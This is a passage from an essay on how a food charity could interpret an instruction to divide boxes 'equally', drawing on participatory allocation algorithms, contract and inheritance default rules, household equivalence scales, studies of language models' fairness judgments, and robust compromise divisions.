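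Their evidence comes from San Francisco, where families ranked public schools and a computer assigned places to satisfy the rankings as far as possible. The school district introduced the system in 2011, hoping for diverse classrooms and equal access to good schools, and voted to replace it in 2018. Parents had 72 elementary schools to choose from and relied heavily on what other parents told them. Well-off white families tended to favour the same few schools, and parents without a car could not realistically choose a school across town. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated. A council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, but they could not ask for that by ranking existing schools.

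One can reply that San Francisco's parents said what they wanted for their own children, while participants in Pittsburgh said which organisation ought to receive a donation that most of them would never touch. Combining the Pittsburgh answers into a policy is therefore more reasonable. Self-interest is still possible, since eight participants worked for recipient organisations. Lee and colleagues think it virtually impossible to profit from a dishonest model, because the same model is used to vote on many donations that nobody can foresee. That is convincing for a single delivery, but a pantry with 500 clients would gain from a high weight on size in almost every vote. It would not gain much alone, with 3 votes out of 100, but several large pantries might.

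The assumption of fixed preferences also seems less serious here, because the sessions were meant to help people form a view. Participants moved back and forth between cases and rules, and could revise both. Still, the staff member whose priorities changed with the method shows that the sessions could have led the same person to different views. Revel and Pénigaud, who examine the use of AI to elicit preferences for collective decisions, also stress that people's preferences depend on the context of the decision. They see a role for such tools in helping groups discover and make sense of what their members think. Whether or not the Pittsburgh models should also have cast votes, they served that purpose well.

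The objection about missing options is harder to answer. In the test, the computer excluded any organisation that was not open for at least two hours between the donor's call and six in the evening, so no weights could have helped a pantry that closes at noon. Its manager might have wanted a shared refrigerator or a morning delivery, but the project only covered which organisation should get the next carload.

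On the third assumption, Lee and colleagues concede that a vote may not be enough where opinions are polarised, and that people may need to debate the matter in public. At the workshop, five participants discussed their models and how much influence each group should have. Participants also saw the other groups' average models, but they did not have to agree on anything. More discussion might have exposed the question behind the dispute about size, which the vote did not reveal.

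Robertson and Salehi still see some value in collecting preferences, and they cite the Pittsburgh project as evidence that doing so can build trust among people with roughly equal power and resources. They also suggest that families could have a say in a school system's settings, such as the order of its priority categories, as the Pittsburgh participants did with the weights. The condition of equal power fits the donors and volunteers better than it fits the clients.

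### Food Drop: fixing the reading in advance

A similar project in Indiana avoided votes. The Indy Hunger Network runs Food Drop, a programme that sends truck drivers to food banks when a buyer has rejected their loads. An employee used to match drivers with food banks by hand, and a small share of the food banks got most of the food. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes the automatic system that replaced manual matching in April 2024. Psomas had also worked on WeBuildAI.

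The designers decided at the outset that food-insecure people, those without reliable access to adequate food, should each receive food of equal value. They assumed that everyone uses the nearest food bank and that each food bank divides its donations equally.

For each driver, the program finds the food bank nearest to the starting point and the one nearest to the destination. It picks whichever has so far received less per person. Suppose the first serves 10,000 people and has received $5,000 worth of food, while the second serves 40,000 people and has received $12,000 worth. The first has received 50 cents per person and the second 30 cents, so the truck goes to the second, although it has received more in total. If the food bank declines, the program looks for another, and after five refusals a human takes over.

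Mertzanidis and colleagues prove that no driver has to travel more than three times the length of the shortest route through a food bank. If that route has length *L*, the food bank nearest to the start is at most *L* away. Driving there and back adds up to at most 2*L*, and driving from the start to the destination adds at most another *L*. The same argument works for the food bank nearest to the destination. They also show that no method can guarantee both a limit below three and meaningful fairness in every case. In experiments with data on food insecurity in Indiana, drivers went only 12 per cent further than necessary on average, and the amounts per person soon became almost equal.

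This rule handles the unit much better than WeBuildAI does. An organisation with 500 clients automatically gets 25 times as much as one with 20 if enough trucks come near it, and anyone can check the result against the stated goal. Food banks also don't have to make comparisons or attend workshops. However, the designers chose the goal. The formula treats all food-insecure people as having the same tastes and needs, and it ignores food from other sources. A food bank with few local donors might object to that, but it can only accept or decline the loads it is offered.

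### What became of the project

Lee and colleagues said their next step was a field trial. Procaccia's spring 2026 lecture still presents results from historical data only, so it does not show whether dispatchers ever used the rule. In *RescueLens*, Raman, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe a different tool that 412 Food Rescue has used since May 2025. It uses a language model to sort volunteers' comments and suggest which donors and recipients the staff should contact. One of the charity's organisers told them that 800 recipients and 500 donors were too many to keep up with. If the charity uses the WeBuildAI rule, it is now applying judgments that 23 people made in the late 2010s to roughly twice as many organisations as in the test.

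Such systems can fall out of use. For *RelAItionship Building* (2025), Kim, Balloli and colleagues interviewed five researchers and practitioners who had worked on AI projects with public participation. Three said the algorithms they had made for non-profit organisations were no longer in use after the handover. Researchers had moved to other universities, or the organisation had changed how it collected data. There is also little funding for maintenance. Five interviews can't show how common this is, and the organisations sometimes benefited in other ways, such as by learning to collect better data. But a charity that plans to build a rule from people's judgments should know who will update it when those people leave or change their minds.

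Kim and colleagues also reviewed 37 projects and found that researchers usually did the recruiting, mostly through organisations. One interviewee had left out a stakeholder group because including it might have added years to the study, but later regretted this and thought even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. The same could apply to the clients in Pittsburgh. A few clients recruited through a pantry could not have represented everyone who eats the food, but they might have asked why nobody was counting meals per person.

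Participants still rarely shape the model itself. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 participatory AI projects, though its collection favours well-documented ones from Europe and North America. Participants helped formulate the problem in 85 projects and took part in governance in 72, but they helped train a model in only 16 and develop one in 9. In Pittsburgh, participants set the models' weights after the researchers had defined equity for them.

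## Adopting a default and writing it down

The Pittsburgh researchers spent a year finding out what 23 people thought. Even a phone call takes time that a dispatcher with a van to load may not have, and her manager may not answer. A default lets her go ahead without asking. If the charity has already decided that "equally" means equally per organisation unless a note says otherwise, she can apply that reading and tell her manager she did.

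Contract lawyers have a detailed theory of defaults, because contracts always leave something out. Suppose a buyer and a seller agree on a price for some timber but forget to say who pays for transport. As Boardman (2013) explains in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, courts use default rules to fill such gaps. A majoritarian default is the term that most buyers and sellers would have chosen. A penalty default, a concept that Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, is a term that at least one party would dislike, which gives that party a reason to raise the matter beforehand and so reveal what it knows. For example, if courts refused to enforce any sale that left out the quantity, traders would take care to state one. Scholars have argued ever since over which existing rules, if any, are penalty defaults, but the idea is still useful for designing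 new rules.

### Grounds for choosing a default

For the charity, a majoritarian default would be whatever most managers want when they write "share equally". This works best when the manager had an intent but didn't state it, since the most common reading is then the best guess. Without a record of what managers meant by earlier notes, the staff may assume that most people think as they do.

The charity could also choose a default based on its purpose. If it exists to feed poor people, there is a strong case for R3, even if few managers would think of it when writing a note. This approach doesn't need a survey, but a purpose is often as vague as the instruction. "To relieve hunger" fits both R2 and R3, and is an even better fit for the reading that counts nourishment.

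A third consideration is how easily the dispatcher can correct a mistake. She can send more boxes next week, but she can hardly ask for boxes back. Across R1 to R4, the smallest deliveries are 100 boxes for A, 200 for B and 150 for C. If she sends those 450 boxes and keeps 150 in the warehouse, she can still carry out any of the four readings exactly. Under R2 the remaining 150 would all go to C, and under R4 each organisation would get 50 more. This requires a second trip, and it doesn't work if the food will spoil or the manager never replies.

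A penalty default is suitable when someone else has the missing information. The manager knows best what she meant, so the charity could decide that no van leaves until the note names a unit. The directors know best what is in their storerooms. If the charity used R4, it could assume that an organisation that sent no stock figure had as many boxes as C, which has the fullest storeroom. A, whose storeroom is empty, would then get nothing until it replied, so its director would probably reply at once.

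But if she were on holiday, A's clients would go without food because of her silence. A trader who forgets to state a quantity at least bears part of the loss himself. A penalty default also can't prompt people who have never heard of it. The charity would do better to choose a mild penalty, such as a day's delay, and remind the directors first.

### Dividing an estate without a will

Legislators have had to settle the unit of distribution for inheritance in writing, because people often die without a will. Suppose a woman leaves $600,000. One of her three children is alive. The second died before her and left one child, and the third died before her and left three. "Equally among my descendants" could mean at least three things:

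| Rule | Living child | Grandchild without siblings | Each of the three siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| By family branch | $200,000 | $200,000 | $66,667 |
| Equally per taker | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Per capita at each generation | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Under the first rule, which lawyers call *per stirpes*, each branch of the family gets a third, and grandchildren divide the share their parent would have had. Under the second, five people inherit and each gets a fifth. Under the third, the living child gets a third, as under the first, but the four grandchildren split the remaining $400,000 equally, so each gets $100,000.

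Massachusetts uses the third rule. *Mass. General Laws c.190B § 2-106* follows the Uniform Probate Code, a model inheritance law that US states can adopt in whole or in part. The comment printed with it gives two reasons for the rule, which are that it is popular and that it serves the code's purpose of giving equal shares to people who are equally related to the person who died. Before 1990 the code did this when all the children had died, because the grandchildren then shared equally. The 1990 version corrected the case where one child was still alive. The code had divided the estate by branch in that case, so in the example one grandchild would have received three times as much as each of her cousins.

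In the 1980s, members of the American College of Trust and Estate Counsel asked their clients which system they preferred. Of 761 responses, 541 (71 per cent) were for per capita at each generation, 145 for per stirpes and 70 for the code's earlier rule. Few defaults have such good evidence, but people who consult an estate lawyer usually end up with a will. The default applies to people who die without one, and their preferences may differ.

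Other states have chosen differently. Greenleaf Trust, a Michigan trust company, lists Michigan, Arizona, Colorado, Hawaii, New York and North Carolina among the states that have adopted the newer rule, and Ohio, Pennsylvania and Texas among those with a "modern per stirpes" rule. It also puts Massachusetts in the second group, contrary to the statute, so anyone dividing an actual estate should read the current law. *Intestate Distribution to Issue*, a general guide, estimates that about a third of the states use strict per stirpes and about half use a rule that starts from the nearest generation with a living member. In this family, both rules produce the first row of the table. None of the systems compared in the Massachusetts comment gives each taker $120,000, so a woman who wanted that would have to write a will.

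The model code helps people do this by fixing the meaning of the usual phrases. *Section 2-709. Representation; Per Capita at Each Generation* (2015) sets out a definite calculation for wills that leave property "per stirpes" or "by representation". A charity could do the same by giving its managers a short list of phrases, such as "equally per client", each with a formula attached. A manager could then depart from the default by adding only two words.

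Such definitions need dates because the meaning of a term can change. According to Greenleaf Trust, "by representation" used to mean per stirpes in Michigan, but in documents adopted after 1 April 2000 it means per capita at each generation. Older documents keep the older meaning. If the woman in the example had written "by representation" in a Michigan will, the grandchild without siblings would get $200,000 under a will from 1999 but $100,000 under one from 2001.

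The count of shares must also be hard to manipulate. In an example from the Massachusetts comment, an estate is split equally between a living son, who has two children, and a grandchild whose parent has died. The son might refuse his half so that it passes to his children. If the law then divided the whole estate as though he had died first, the three grandchildren would get a third each, and his side of the family would increase its share from a half to two thirds. The law prevents this by passing on only the half he refused. R1 has a similar weakness. If organisation A registered its evening kitchen as a separate partner, there would be four organisations with 150 boxes each, and A would collect 300 instead of 200. The charity therefore has to define what counts as an organisation, as well as choose the organisation as the unit.

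### Dividing money between households

With households, the specifier may also have to allow for people who share costs. Suppose a charity has $1,200 to divide between a person who lives alone and a family of four. Dividing it equally by household gives each $600, while dividing it equally by person gives the single person $240 and the family $960.

A third default lies in between. Four people who live together need more money than one, but less than four times as much, because they can share a kitchen and a heating bill. Statisticians comparing the living standards of households of different sizes often assume that needs grow with the square root of the number of members. The family then counts as two (√4) and the single person as one, so the family gets $800 and the single person $400.

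All three use the same formula, which gives a household with *n* members a share proportional to *n*ᵉ. The exponent *e* is 0 for equal amounts per household, 1 for equal amounts per person and 0.5 for the square-root scale. A value of 0.7 would give the single person about $330 and the family about $870. Anyone told to "adjust for household size" therefore still has to choose *e*.

The right value depends on what the money is for. A high value suits food aid, because four people eat roughly four times as much as one, but a low value suits fuel aid, because heating a flat for four costs little more than heating it for one. A charity that adopts the square-root scale as its default for cash grants and then applies it to food parcels will leave large families short.

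The household example also shows a weakness of majoritarian defaults. Suppose 55 per cent of instruction-givers mean equal amounts per person and 45 per cent mean equal amounts per household. The majoritarian default is then per person. When that default is wrong, the single person gets $240 instead of $600, a shortfall of 0.60. When the per-household default is wrong, the family gets $600 instead of $960, a shortfall of 0.375. The expected shortfall is 0.27 (0.45 × 0.60) for the per-person default and 0.21 (0.55 × 0.375) for the per-household default. A charity that wants to limit the harm from mistakes may reasonably choose the per-household default, even though it is wrong slightly more often.

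### When nobody writes the default down

If the charity has no default and gives the manager's note to a language model, the model will still produce an allocation. Whatever reading fits that allocation then becomes, in effect, the default, although nobody chose it.

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, compared four models with people who had answered the same questions in an earlier experiment. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. Each question described a few people, some objects and how much each object was worth to each person, and asked for the fairest division. The researchers put every question to every model 100 times. One question had three people, three objects and 5 units of money:

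| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person gets the object with the same number, they receive 45, 40 and 45 by their own valuations. Adding the money to the second person's share brings everyone to 45, but the third person would rather have object 1, which is worth 50 to him. If the third person gets the money instead, the division is envy-free, meaning that nobody prefers anyone else's share, but the second person has only 40.

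People gave everyone equal value in 55.1 per cent of their answers and chose the envy-free division in 12.7 per cent. GPT-4o gave everyone equal value in 8 per cent of its answers and Gemini in 2 per cent, while Claude and Llama never did. The models hardly ever chose the envy-free division. On another question, which involved no money, 32.6 per cent of the human answers were the one division with exactly equal values. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did.

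At least for GPT-4o and Claude, part of the difficulty seems to have been finding an equal division, so their allocations may not show that they gave equality less weight than people do. When Hosseini and Khanna gave the models four or five ready-made divisions to choose from, GPT-4o picked the equal-value one more than 60 per cent of the time on each of the five questions tested. Claude picked it more than 70 per cent of the time on all but one, while Gemini and Llama almost never did. The models' explanations often described handing out objects one at a time to whoever valued them highly, and they contained errors in comparing numbers. From the allocation alone, the person who wrote the instruction can't tell whether a model applied a different standard or tried to apply hers and failed.

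Stating the standard in the prompt was not enough to solve this. When the prompt described the model as caring about minimising inequality, GPT-4o minimised inequality in about 17 per cent of its answers, and the other three models hardly ever did. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may calculate better, but anyone who gives a model a written default should check the resulting numbers against it.

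Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, tested more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, and looked at the reasons some of them gave. In each case, four pirates divide ten items, and the model plays one of them and judges its own share. Some questions were about whether the share is acceptable, and others about whether the pirate would rather keep it or swap with someone else. Each model answered the same 1,500 questions as a group of 150 people and had the same information.

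Three of the models, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4-14B, wrote out their reasoning. Han and colleagues used another language model to label the standard each answer relied on, and a second labelling model largely agreed. The table shows the most common standard for divisions that were not envy-free.

| What the model could see | Question | Leading standard | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
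| Its own share only | Acceptable? | At least a quarter of the total value | 75–100% |
| All the shares, with its own valuations | Acceptable? | At least a quarter of the total value | 28–47% |
| All the shares, with information on the others' valuations too | Acceptable? | No envy | 56–95% |
| All the shares | Keep or swap? | Its own gain | 65–97% |

So the standard depended mainly on the question and the information supplied. But when a division really was envy-free, the models usually defended it as envy-free, however the question was worded.

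Some of this variation is reasonable. A pirate who is offered a swap has reason to think about his own gain, and a model that can't see the other shares can't check for envy. Han and colleagues describe the two questions as different decisions, and people's answers also changed with the question. They accepted 73 per cent of shares when asked whether the share was acceptable, but kept only 31 per cent when offered a swap. The models' explanations may also leave out part of what led to their answers. The variation is still a problem for designers, because an assistant may apply one standard when the question is whether an organisation would accept its delivery and another when the question is whether it would prefer another organisation's. Han and colleagues advise designers to choose the question deliberately and to have the model report its standard alongside its recommendation.

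Neither study directly tests ambiguity about the currency. Both gave the models numerical values for every item and treated individuals as the unit, and the pirates did not differ in need or merit. The ambiguous database questions that Xu and colleagues used are more like the manager's note. A direct test would give a model the note, vary whether the prompt listed clients, poor clients or stock, and record how often the model's reading changed without the model mentioning it.

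### What AI developers tell their models to do

Two developers have published long documents on how their models should handle unclear requests. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic wants its model Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what people want, and to take requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, whereas one who asks for an essay to flow better probably doesn't want new content. Claude should also consider the aim behind a request and the standards the user would take for granted.

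OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, whose October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all of a user's files when asked to clean up the desktop. To prevent such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. The February 2025 version also had a guideline on stating assumptions, as thezvi noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI updated the document on 18 August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* list changes concerning teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, along with unspecified smaller edits.

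Looking for the most plausible interpretation is close to applying a majoritarian default, except that it aims at what this user wants rather than what most users want. It helps when the manager had an unstated intent. For example, an assistant that knows the charity always counts clients might correctly infer R2. If she had no reading in mind, or if the note came from a divided board, there may be no plausible interpretation, and the assistant will have to ask or propose one.

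Askell and colleagues also explain why Anthropic generally prefers judgment to fixed rules. Rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but they can lead to bad results in situations their writers did not foresee. A fixed default suits a weekly delivery to the same three organisations, because few situations are unforeseen and the directors will want to know in advance how many boxes to expect. An assistant that divides many different things for many different people has more reason to use judgment, provided it says which reading it chose.

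These documents describe intentions, and behaviour may differ. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is imperfect, and OpenAI says its document partly describes its models and partly sets a target for them. OpenAI also lets users and developers override most of the guidelines. A charity can therefore put its own default in the instructions it gives an assistant. It should not expect general advice about plausible interpretations to settle whether to divide among organisations or among clients.

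### What to put in the record

A written default should contain enough for a new dispatcher to apply it and for a director to argue with it. For the 600 boxes, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Reading | "Equally" means the same number of boxes delivered to each partner organisation. Sites that share a partnership agreement count as one organisation. This applies to notes written from 1 November. |
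| Reason | The notes list organisations, and this reading has the lowest expected shortfall on our estimates. We have not confirmed that the manager meant it. |
| Alternatives rejected | Per client (100, 200, 300): our client counts are out of date. Per poor client (200, 250, 150): the board has not decided to give poor clients priority. By stock after delivery (150, 250, 200): we receive no regular stock reports. |
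| Who may override it | The manager, by naming another reading in a note. Directors can send her objections, and she replies within a week. |
| Review date | 1 May, or sooner if a partner joins or leaves, or if the largest serves more than four times as many clients as the smallest. |

The entry for the reason should make clear whether the default is a guess about what the manager meant, a decision she has made or a stopgap. Otherwise a later dispatcher may treat a guess as settled policy. If the board left the word vague because its members disagreed, a definite default gives one side what it wanted without a board vote. The entry should then include this, and the default should expire at the next board meeting.

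The charity should give numbers for the rejected alternatives, so that the director of C can see at once that she would get 100 more boxes if it counted clients. It should also record whether it rejected each reading on principle or for lack of data. A charity that lacked stock figures, as Feeding America did, and wrote down only its rule might go on ignoring stock long after it could have collected the figures. Here, staff can see from the entry on client counts that updating them would reopen the case for R2.

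The dispatcher should also log every override. If the manager replaces the default in six notes out of ten, the default no longer reflects what she usually wants, and the review should happen before May.

The record is of little use if the manager never sees it. The dispatcher can put one line on each delivery sheet: "600 boxes, divided equally per organisation; equal amounts per client would be 100, 200 and 300." An AI system can include the same line with its answer. Anyone who disagrees then has something specific to correct, and the manager can correct it without knowing the terms "currency" and "unit".

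### Whether defaults favour the people who set them

Critics can object that a temporary default tends to become permanent, and that whoever writes it can choose one that suits them. For example, if the director of C drafted the charity's default, she could choose equal amounts per client. After a year, each organisation would have hired staff and made promises to clients based on its usual delivery, and any change would look like taking something away.

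Inheritance law gives some support to the worry about permanence. Waggoner proposed an alternative to the model code's system in a 1971 article, which the Massachusetts comment cites, but the code did not change until 1990. By the rough count above, most states would still divide the example estate by branch, although 71 per cent of survey responses favoured the newer rule. Inertia may not be the only reason, since legislators may have doubted that lawyers' clients were typical or may have preferred to treat branches equally.

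In *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, Ben-Shahar (2009) considers gaps in contracts that are purely about who gets what, such as a missing price. No price is best for the buyer and the seller jointly, because whatever one gains the other loses. He argues that a default meant to reproduce the bargain the parties would have struck must therefore reflect their bargaining power, and so favour the stronger party. The 600 boxes are similar, since every extra box for C is one fewer for A or B. But the manager asked for an equal division, and she presumably didn't want the boxes to go to whichever director bargained hardest. The theory is more useful to her as a prediction that if the directors settle the default among themselves, it will probably favour the strongest organisation.

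The main reply to the critics is that having no written default is not neutral. At 412 Food Rescue, the dispatchers' habits concentrated donations on a few organisations. The others found it hard to object because nobody had decided on that division or written it down. A written default may last just as long, but its opponents can at least quote it and work out what they lose under it.

The charity can also limit the advantage of whoever writes the rule. It can have someone with no stake in the outcome draft it, and publish the figures under each alternative before adopting one. It can let the default lapse on the review date unless the manager renews it, so that those who benefit from it must argue for keeping it. It can also phase in a change over several deliveries, which answers the objection about broken promises without making the old rule permanent.

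These measures help people who know about the rule and have time to contest it. The director of A may read the delivery sheet every week, but her clients will probably never see it. If only directors object, the charity will tend to correct defaults that are unfair to organisations but not those that are unfair to the people who eat the food. The charity could reduce this problem by posting the default where clients collect their boxes and asking some of them about it at each review.

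## Choosing an allocation that does tolerably well under every reading

A default commits the charity to one reading. If that reading is wrong, somebody bears the whole loss, as C does when the dispatcher follows R1 but her manager meant R2. The dispatcher may prefer a robust allocation, which will probably not be exactly what her manager meant but will not be far off.

### The best worst case for the 600 boxes

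Across R1 to R4, the most A could get is 200 boxes, the most B could get is 250 and the most C could get is 300. If the dispatcher delivered these amounts, no organisation could complain under any reading. But they add up to 750 boxes and she has only 600, so she gives each organisation 600/750, or 80 per cent, of its largest entitlement. A gets 160 boxes, B 200 and C 240.

The shortfall is then 0.20 under every reading. A gets 160 of the 200 boxes that R1 and R3 give it, B gets 200 of the 250 that R3 and R4 give it, and C gets 240 of the 300 that R2 gives it. No other division has a smaller worst shortfall. If every organisation is to get at least a fraction *t* of the most that any reading gives it, A needs 200*t* boxes, B needs 250*t* and C needs 300*t*. Together they need 750*t*, and there are only 600 boxes, so *t* is at most 0.8. At 0.8 all 600 are used, so 160, 200 and 240 is the only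 division that reaches it.

The same calculation works for any stock *S* and any list of readings. If *M*ᵢ is the most that any reading grants party *i*, then

party *i* gets *S* × *M*ᵢ / (sum of all the *M*s), and the guarantee is *S* / (sum of all the *M*s).

When all the readings agree, the *M*s add up to *S* and the guarantee is 100 per cent. The more the readings disagree about who should get most, the lower the guarantee. But with three organisations it can't fall below a third, because none of them can be due more than the whole stock under any reading.

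### Other standards for a compromise

The best worst case is only one way to define "tolerably well". The table compares it with some alternatives. The middle columns show the shortfall under each reading, and the last column averages them using the dispatcher's starting weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Standard | A, B, C | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
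| Best worst case | 160, 200, 240 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Never more than 0.25 short | 187, 188, 225 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Plain average of R1 to R4 | 162.5, 225, 212.5 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Weighted average of R1 to R4 | 165, 215, 220 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Lowest expected shortfall | 200, 200, 200 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

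In the second row, the dispatcher accepts a shortfall of up to 0.25 under any reading. To stay within that tolerance, she must give at least 150 boxes to A, 187.5 to B and 225 to C. That leaves 37.5 boxes, which she can allocate for other reasons, such as a shorter drive. In the table, she uses them to get as close as possible to R1, the reading she thinks most likely. She couldn't meet a tolerance of 0.15 with her 600 boxes, because it would require 637.5.

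Averaging the four allocations protects C less well, though it is the compromise most people would try first. C gets 212.5 boxes, 71 per cent of its share under R2, because the other three readings bring the average down. Averaging the allocations also doesn't produce the lowest average shortfall. With the starting weights, R1 itself does. Moving one box from A to C would add 1/200 to the shortfall under R1 and take 1/300 off the shortfall under R2. With weights of 0.4 and 0.3, that is an increase of 0.002 and a decrease of 0.001. Every other small change also raises the average shortfall. A dispatcher who trusts her weights and cares only about the average shortfall therefore has no reason to compromise here.

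Another standard is to choose the division whose largest regret across the readings is smallest. A division's regret under a reading is its shortfall minus the smallest shortfall possible under that reading. The dispatcher can carry out each of R1 to R4 exactly, so the smallest possible shortfall is always 0 and regret equals shortfall. This standard therefore picks the same division as the best worst case.

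The two standards differ when one reading can't be fully met. Suppose C has room for only 200 more boxes. If the manager meant R2, C will be at least a third short whatever the dispatcher does. The best worst case then requires giving C 200 boxes but hardly restricts the rest, since A could get anything from 133 to 233 without increasing the worst shortfall. The regret standard leaves out the unavoidable loss and gives A about 185 boxes, B 230 and C 185, which makes the largest regret about 0.08. The regret standard is more sensible here, because an unavoidable loss under R2 is no reason to accept avoidable losses under the other readings.

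Uncertain Futures' *Robustness metrics measure how performance of an alternative changes in different scenarios* lists as common measures the best worst case, the smallest regret and the share of scenarios in which an option passes a threshold. By the last measure, with a threshold of 0.15, the dispatcher would accept failing under R2 and deliver the same 185, 230 and 185, which passes under the other three readings. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, examined when such measures agree and tested their framework on case studies from Australia, Italy and the Netherlands. Measures can rank the same options differently, so a specifier who calls an allocation robust should say by which measure.

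### How the list of readings changes the result

Choosing the division with the best worst case takes no account of how likely each reading is. If someone adds a reading under which only organisations with empty storerooms should get anything, A would get all 600 boxes under that reading. The largest entitlements would then be 600, 250 and 300, a total of 1,150. Each organisation would be guaranteed only 52 per cent of its largest entitlement, down from 80 per cent, and the division would become roughly 313 boxes for A, 130 for B and 157 for C. B and C would each lose more than a third of their boxes because of a reading that perhaps nobody holds. If the dispatcher instead used the weighted average and gave the new reading a weight of 0.01, A would gain only about four boxes.

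Averages have the opposite weakness, because they change when a reading is repeated. If the dispatcher adds two variants of R3 that lead to the same deliveries, the plain average moves to 175, 233 and 192, and C loses about 20 boxes. The allocation with the best worst case stays at 160, 200 and 240, since repeating a reading doesn't change anyone's largest entitlement.

The directors could exploit this. C's director might propose a reading that grants C 400 boxes, for example by counting storeroom space. If the dispatcher accepted it, the allocation with the best worst case would give C 282 boxes instead of 240. If A's director persuaded the dispatcher to strike out R2, C's share would fall to about 185. In Pittsburgh, removing one recipient from the list could change which of the others won under the Borda rule. The directors here have more to gain because they can invent readings as well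 as remove them.

It therefore matters more than usual that someone would sincerely defend each reading. The dispatcher should also close the list before anyone works out the deliveries. If she doubts an extreme reading but can't rule it out, she can give it a weaker guarantee than the others. Guaranteeing 75 per cent under R1 to R4 takes 562.5 boxes, and she could give the remaining 37.5 to A. The deliveries are again 187, 188 and 225, so the new reading has some influence but doesn't determine the whole delivery.

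A longer list of readings is harder to satisfy when the goods can't be divided. In *Simultaneously Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items Across Multiple Dimensions*, Kawase and Sanpui (2025) study items that each party values on several scales at once. Because whole items often make perfect equality impossible, they allow one party to envy another if removing a few items from the other's share would end the envy.

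They give an example, from earlier work by Bu and colleagues, in which allowing for one item isn't enough. In terms of food, two organisations have to divide three crates, one each of tinned fish, dried apricots and fresh peas. The fish and the peas contain protein, the apricots and the peas contain fibre, and the fish and the apricots keep well. Two crates have to go to the same organisation, and any two share a quality that the third lacks. If one organisation gets only the fish, it has no fibre, while the other has two crates with fibre and is still ahead after one of them is removed. With only two of the three qualities on the list, a division that passes the test always exists.

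Kawase and Sanpui prove that for two parties and *l* scales, allowing for 2*l* − 1 items is always enough, and that the number needed in the worst case keeps growing as one adds scales. A charity that divides a few pallets should therefore expect less from a compromise than one that divides hundreds of small boxes.

### Giving each reading part of the stock

The dispatcher could split the stock into parts and divide each part according to a different reading, instead of looking for one division that partly satisfies them all. Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* for scarce medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

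Many US states had planned to ration ventilators by a single score. One widely used version gives patients one to four points each for the severity of their organ failure, their other illnesses and their age group, and puts those with the fewest points first. A 30-year-old with serious organ failure and no other illness gets three points for organ failure and one for each of the other criteria, for a total of five. A 65-year-old with mild organ failure and no other illness also gets five, with three of the points for age. They tie because two steps in age count exactly as much as two steps in organ failure. Pathak and colleagues object that values such as saving the most lives and giving younger people a chance to live through life's stages have no common scale. A single score also can't easily guarantee a disadvantaged group a certain share of the supply.

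In a reserve system, the authorities divide the supply into categories and rank people separately in each. One category might go to the patients most likely to survive, another to health workers and a third to people from disadvantaged areas. The authorities still have to decide how large each category is, but they don't have to decide how many years of age should count as much as one step in the severity of organ failure. People who disagree about values can then bargain over quantities, which they may find easier.

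Pathak and colleagues warn that policymakers can defeat their own purpose by choosing the wrong reserve system when people qualify for more than one category. In the study's first version, *Leaving No Ethical Value Behind* (2020), they stressed the order in which the categories are filled. Suppose there are four doses of a medicine, two reserved for nurses and two for anyone, and the oldest come first in both categories. The candidates are nurses aged 70, 60 and 40 and other patients aged 65 and 55. If the hospital fills the nurses' category first, the nurses aged 70 and 60 get those doses, and the patients aged 65 and 55 get the others. The same four people would have got the medicine without any reserve. If the hospital fills the open category first, the 70-year-old nurse and the 65-year-old patient get those doses and the nurses aged 60 and 40 get the reserved ones, so three nurses are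 treated instead of two.

The dispatcher faces a similar problem. Suppose she uses her weights to assign 240 boxes to R1, 180 to R2, 120 to R3 and 60 to R4. The first three parts together give A 150 boxes, B 190 and C 200. She then applies R4, which equalises the stock per client. Counting the boxes just delivered, A and C have three boxes for each client and B has 2.4, so all 60 go to B. The final division is 150, 250 and 200, the same as if she had applied R4 to all 600 boxes, so the reading with the smallest part has determined the whole result.

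If she fills R4's part first, A gets 37 of those boxes, B gets 23 and C gets none, because C's storeroom is already the fullest. After the other three parts, the totals are 187 for A, 213 for B and 200 for C. She can avoid the problem by giving each organisation a tenth of what it would get if all 600 boxes were divided under R4, regardless of the other parts. The totals are then 165, 215 and 220, which is the weighted average in the table.

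She could also take turns, following R1 for four of every ten deliveries, R2 for three, R3 for two and R4 for one. If the figures stayed the same, each organisation would receive the weighted average over the ten deliveries. Each delivery would follow a recognisable rule, but A would get only 100 boxes in three of the weeks, and larger deliveries in other weeks wouldn't feed its clients during those three.

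### Satisfying several measures at once

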